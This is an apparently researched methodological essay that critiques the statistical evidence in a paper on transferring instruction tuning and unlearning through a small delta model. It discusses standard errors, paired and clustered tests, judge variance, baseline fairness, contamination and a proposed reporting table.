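The same 110M delta model scores 21 to 27 points higher on the first 50 prompts than on the full set. The difference is three to four standard errors on every model, so the first 50 prompts are evidently not a typical sample. AlpacaEval combines five datasets, and the first 50 prompts may all come from one of them. A reader who compared the 72% for the smallest delta model with the 50% in the main table would wrongly conclude that the smallest works best.

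On the 70B model, the 42M delta model beat the 110M one by 82% to 74%, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the larger delta model may overfit. The difference is four prompts out of 50. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the 42M version won four prompts that the 110M version lost and the two had the same verdict on all the others. Even then, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result 12.5% of the time (2 × ½⁴), so the difference cannot be statistically significant, whichever prompts each version won.

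The claim that α can compensate for training mistakes is only slightly better supported. Raising α increased an undertrained delta model's score by five prompts, a gain that could happen by chance at least 6% of the time. Lowering α to 0.75 increased an overtrained model's score from 48% to 64%, or eight prompts. The second gain could be significant, but Wu and colleagues reported the best of several α values, so it needs checking on other prompts.

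The finding that a very small delta model can help a very large model still holds. With the 15M delta model, the 70B model won 36 of the first 50 prompts. Without a delta model, it won only about 93 of all 805, and it is very unlikely that 36 of those wins were in the first 50. It is less clear whether the 110M delta model is better than the 15M one. It won seven more prompts on Llama 2 7B and eight more on the 13B model, but only one more on each of the other two models.

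### Comparing answers prompt by prompt

The ablations of LogSoftmax and the prefix rule start from the same scores as the main table, so they apparently used all 805 prompts. Here the problem is that the effects are small, at about 2 and 3 points. A paired comparison can detect smaller effects because it compares two systems on each prompt and so removes much of the variation in difficulty between prompts. Miller gives its standard error as

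SE of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

If the verdicts with and without LogSoftmax have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference for Llama 2 13B falls from 2.4 points to 1.7. Similarly, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across more than 100,000 pairs of models that the paired error of a difference is usually about the same as one model's own error. If that holds for win rates, the LogSoftmax effect is only about 1.2 standard errors, which fits the mathematical argument that LogSoftmax should have no effect. The prefix rule's advantage is about 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance. Two versions of the same system may well agree more often than two separate models, so checking the actual verdicts could settle the matter.

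Averaging several sampled answers to each prompt makes it possible to detect even smaller differences between models. On HumanEval's 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest detectable difference between two models is 11 points with an unpaired test, 8 with a paired test, and only 2 to 4 with a paired test on averaged answers. Miller points out that lowering the temperature (the randomness of sampling) is not a substitute for averaging, because it changes the behaviour being tested.

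When several receiving models are compared, some differences will look significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of simulations, compared with 4% after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs appeared to differ before correction and three after. Testing one gain per receiving model, chosen in advance, requires a much milder correction than testing every pair.

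Failing to find a difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good. Wu and colleagues call CMC's unlearning performance "comparable to LoRA", the method they use for direct tuning. To support such a claim, an evaluator can set the largest acceptable difference beforehand, say 3 points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between -3 and +3 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) combines this kind of test with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed.

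### When 200 questions are worth 70

The formula for the standard error assumes the questions are independent. TOFU has 20 questions about each author, and a model that has kept one fact about an author may well have kept others. If scores on questions about the same author have a correlation of 0.1, the variance rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. The standard error is then 1.7 times as large, and 200 questions about 10 authors give as much information as 69 independent ones.

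The effect can be even larger on real benchmarks. Miller found that grouping questions by reading passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading comprehension test. Evaluators should therefore group questions by author when computing standard errors on TOFU, and by original question when testing paraphrases or translations. TOFU's smallest forget set has only two authors, too few for any formula to reliably estimate how much results vary between authors.

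### Training runs, judges and models

All four of CMC's gains come from a single delta model, so one unusually good training run would raise all four. The gains are therefore not independent tests of the training method, and more prompts don't reduce the uncertainty from training.

Shihab, Afrin and Sharma (2026), in *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing*, do better in this respect. They use a small model to learn how much old training data to mix in when tuning a larger one, and average results over the same three random seeds for each method. They warn that three seeds don't eliminate the uncertainty from training. With three runs, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction, compared with 1.96 with many runs.

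Repeated runs can't replace error bars over prompts. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. If each model always gives the same answers, repeating the test shows no variation, yet another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

The choice of judge is another source of error that adding prompts doesn't remove. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ordinary standard errors in two applications, on safety and political ideology, were 53% to 70% too small once the choice of judge and prompt wording counted as uncertain, so the true errors were two to three times as large. In the safety test, differences between three judges accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. The correction for a transfer gain is probably smaller,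 because some of a judge's leniency cancels when the same judge scores the model before and after. Still, if more judging is possible, adding a second judge may help more than adding a second set of prompts.

The choice of receiving models creates the uncertainty that is hardest to reduce. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate for the wider population has a wider confidence interval. Similarly, a claim that a method works on "various models" extends to models that nobody has tested. Messing treats the models as fixed and so makes no claim about untested ones.

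CMC has three receiving models for instruction tuning, with an average gain of 32.8 points and a standard deviation of 6. These models are not a random sample, but even if they were, the 95% interval for the average gain across all models would be about 18 to 48 points, and the gain on the next model could be anywhere from 3 to 62. Two of the three are larger versions of the source model, so Mistral 7B provides the only evidence on transfer to another family. Testing one more family would be more informative than testing several more sizes of Llama 2.

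### Fair treatment of the other methods

Wu and colleagues compare CMC with their own version of proxy-tuning, which uses a 110M expert. This version raised Llama 2 13B's win rate from 5.34% to 10.47%, closing only 7% of the gap, and lowered the 70B model's from 11.55% to 8.59%. In the original experiments, Liu and colleagues used a 7B expert and raised Llama 2 13B's win rate from 2.1% to 83.4% on AlpacaFarm, a similar benchmark, closing 95% of the gap. The two results don't conflict, because Liu's expert was a published chat model with far more training than Wu's.

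The 110M expert is a fair baseline for comparing methods with equally small add-ons. The comparison shows that training the small model alongside a large one works much better than training it alone, but not that a model owner should prefer CMC to proxy-tuning, because an owner can use a bigger expert.

Wu and colleagues had already tuned Llama 2 7B directly, with a score of 68.18%, and could have used it with the original 7B model to steer the 13B and 70B models without further training. This would roughly double the number of parameters that run for each token with the 13B model, from 13 billion to 27 billion, but add only a fifth with the 70B model. The comparison would have shown whether CMC scores lower than this method and, if so, whether using less compute justifies the difference.

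Training effort also differed. For instruction tuning, the delta model made four passes through the data, the directly tuned models two and the proxy expert 16. Different numbers of passes can be fair, because a tiny model may need more, but each method should get a similar search for good settings, using prompts outside the test. Wu and colleagues report trying different numbers of passes for the delta model and the proxy expert, but they report no such search for direct tuning.

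Transfer looks better when the directly tuned model is weak. If more careful tuning had brought Llama 2 7B to 80% instead of 68%, the delta model would have closed 35% of the gap instead of 41%.

The difference in training was larger for unlearning. CMC made four times as many passes through the data as direct tuning and trained all 110 million parameters of the delta model. Direct tuning trained a smaller adapter, which has about 25 million parameters on Llama 2 7B if Wu and colleagues attached it to the same parts of the model as before. CMC's better retention may therefore be partly due to this additional training.

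### What each receiving model brings to the test

Receiving models also differ in ways unrelated to the transfer. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government evaluators, recommends scoring every model's output the same way but allows different prompts when the aim is to find out what each model can do. For a transfer, Llama and Mistral can therefore each have their own chat template, as long as all versions of the same model use the same template.

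Earlier exposure to the type of test is harder to control for. A base model pretrained on thousands of worked mathematics problems can already lay out an answer. The same transferred update may therefore raise its score less than it raises the score of a model with equal mathematical ability but no training on the format. The difference between their gains would then reflect their pretraining data, not how well the update transferred.

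Researchers call this problem "training on the test task", and one remedy is to give every model some practice before the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, first train each model with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding answers that match the majority of its own attempts. Before this practice, fine-tuned versions of a 7B Qwen mathematics model scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. Afterwards the difference almost disappeared, although models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, kept an advantage.

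Models trained on one half of a benchmark's test questions did almost as well on the other half. Ordinary fine-tuning is less stable. It changed a small model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, by over 16% depending on the dataset used.

An evaluator could give the untouched, transferred and directly tuned versions of each receiving model the same practice and then compare the gains that remain. This would be a good test of whether mathematical ability has transferred. It suits AlpacaEval less well because open-ended answers have no majority to agree with, and because instruction tuning is partly meant to teach models to answer in the expected form.

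Contamination is more specific, meaning that a model has seen the test items themselves. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) makes this distinction and checks about 6 million training examples from 309 tasks for overlap with its benchmarks. Test items in the receiving model's pretraining data raise its score before the transfer and leave less room for a gain, while test items in the data used to create the transferred change can inflate the gain on every receiving model.

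The second case is easier to check, because one audit of the tuning data covers all the receiving models. It is relevant to CMC, whose 52,000 requests come from the Alpaca dataset. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched Alpaca's and Vicuna's tuning data for examples of standard classification tasks, and found that both models outperformed the original LLaMA on tasks with more than one example in their data. These examples were not necessarily test items, so they are better evidence of familiarity with the tasks than of leaked answers.

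### A retain-only model for each receiving model

For unlearning, the models differ in their targets as well as their starting points. Wu and colleagues' directly tuned models had forget-set truth ratios of 0.77 for Llama 2 7B, 0.50 for Llama 2 13B and 0.72 for Mistral 7B. The only available reference is the 0.66 that Huang and colleagues measured for a retrained Llama 2 13B. If that were the target for all three, Mistral would be closest and the 13B model furthest away. But a retain-only Llama 2 7B might score 0.77, in which case the tuned 7B model would match its target exactly.

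Besides guessing differently about unseen authors, the three chat models in this experiment may differ in how readily they admit ignorance.

Tokenizers also affect the comparison, because TOFU's probability score is an average per token and so depends on how many tokens the answer is split into. Suppose two models both give a whole answer a probability of 1%. If one tokenizer splits the answer into 10 tokens and the other into 14, the scores are 0.63 and 0.72, although the models are equally likely to reveal the answer.

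Skow and colleagues' formula for access left puts results from different models on a common scale, but it requires a retain-only version of each model. A score of 1 means that the model has forgotten nothing, 0 means that it matches the retain-only model, and a negative score means over-forgetting. With Huang and colleagues' retrained Llama 2 13B as the reference, the ROUGE scores give −0.02 for offset unlearning, −0.59 for direct tuning and −0.64 for CMC. Calculating the same figures for Llama 2 7B and Mistral would take two more fine-tuning runs.

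### A table that allows comparison

A useful reporting table would have a column for each receiving model and benchmark, like the ones below. The entries are CMC's results for Mistral 7B, with standard errors in brackets. "Missing" marks information that Wu and colleagues' paper doesn't give.

| Entry | AlpacaEval win rate | TOFU forget-set ROUGE |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | 805 prompts | missing |
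| Untouched model | 6.83 (0.9) | 1.00 |
| With the delta model | 33.29 (1.7) | 0.00 |
| Directly tuned model | 79.91 (1.4) | 0.00 |
| Directly tuned source model | 68.18 (1.6) | 0.01 |
| Delta model alone | missing | not needed |
| Retain-only model | not needed | missing |
| Main result, with 95% interval | 36% of gap recovered (31% to 41%) | access left: missing |
| Training runs of the delta model | 1 | 1 |
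| Passes through the data, delta and direct | 4 and 2 | 20 and 5 |
| Judge | GPT-4 only | not needed |
| Average answer length | missing | missing |
| Scores on other abilities | missing | 0.99 retained authors, 0.73 real authors, 0.86 world facts |
| Template and decoding settings | missing | missing |

The interval for the gap comes from unpaired errors, so the correct interval may be narrower or wider. It also omits uncertainty from training and from the judge.

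*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, such as the temperature or the prompt template. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half of the cases.

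Most of the missing statistics are easy to calculate once the scores for individual questions are available. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates paired and clustered errors and corrects for multiple comparisons. Publishing those scores and the answers would also let other researchers make paired comparisons with methods developed after the original tests.
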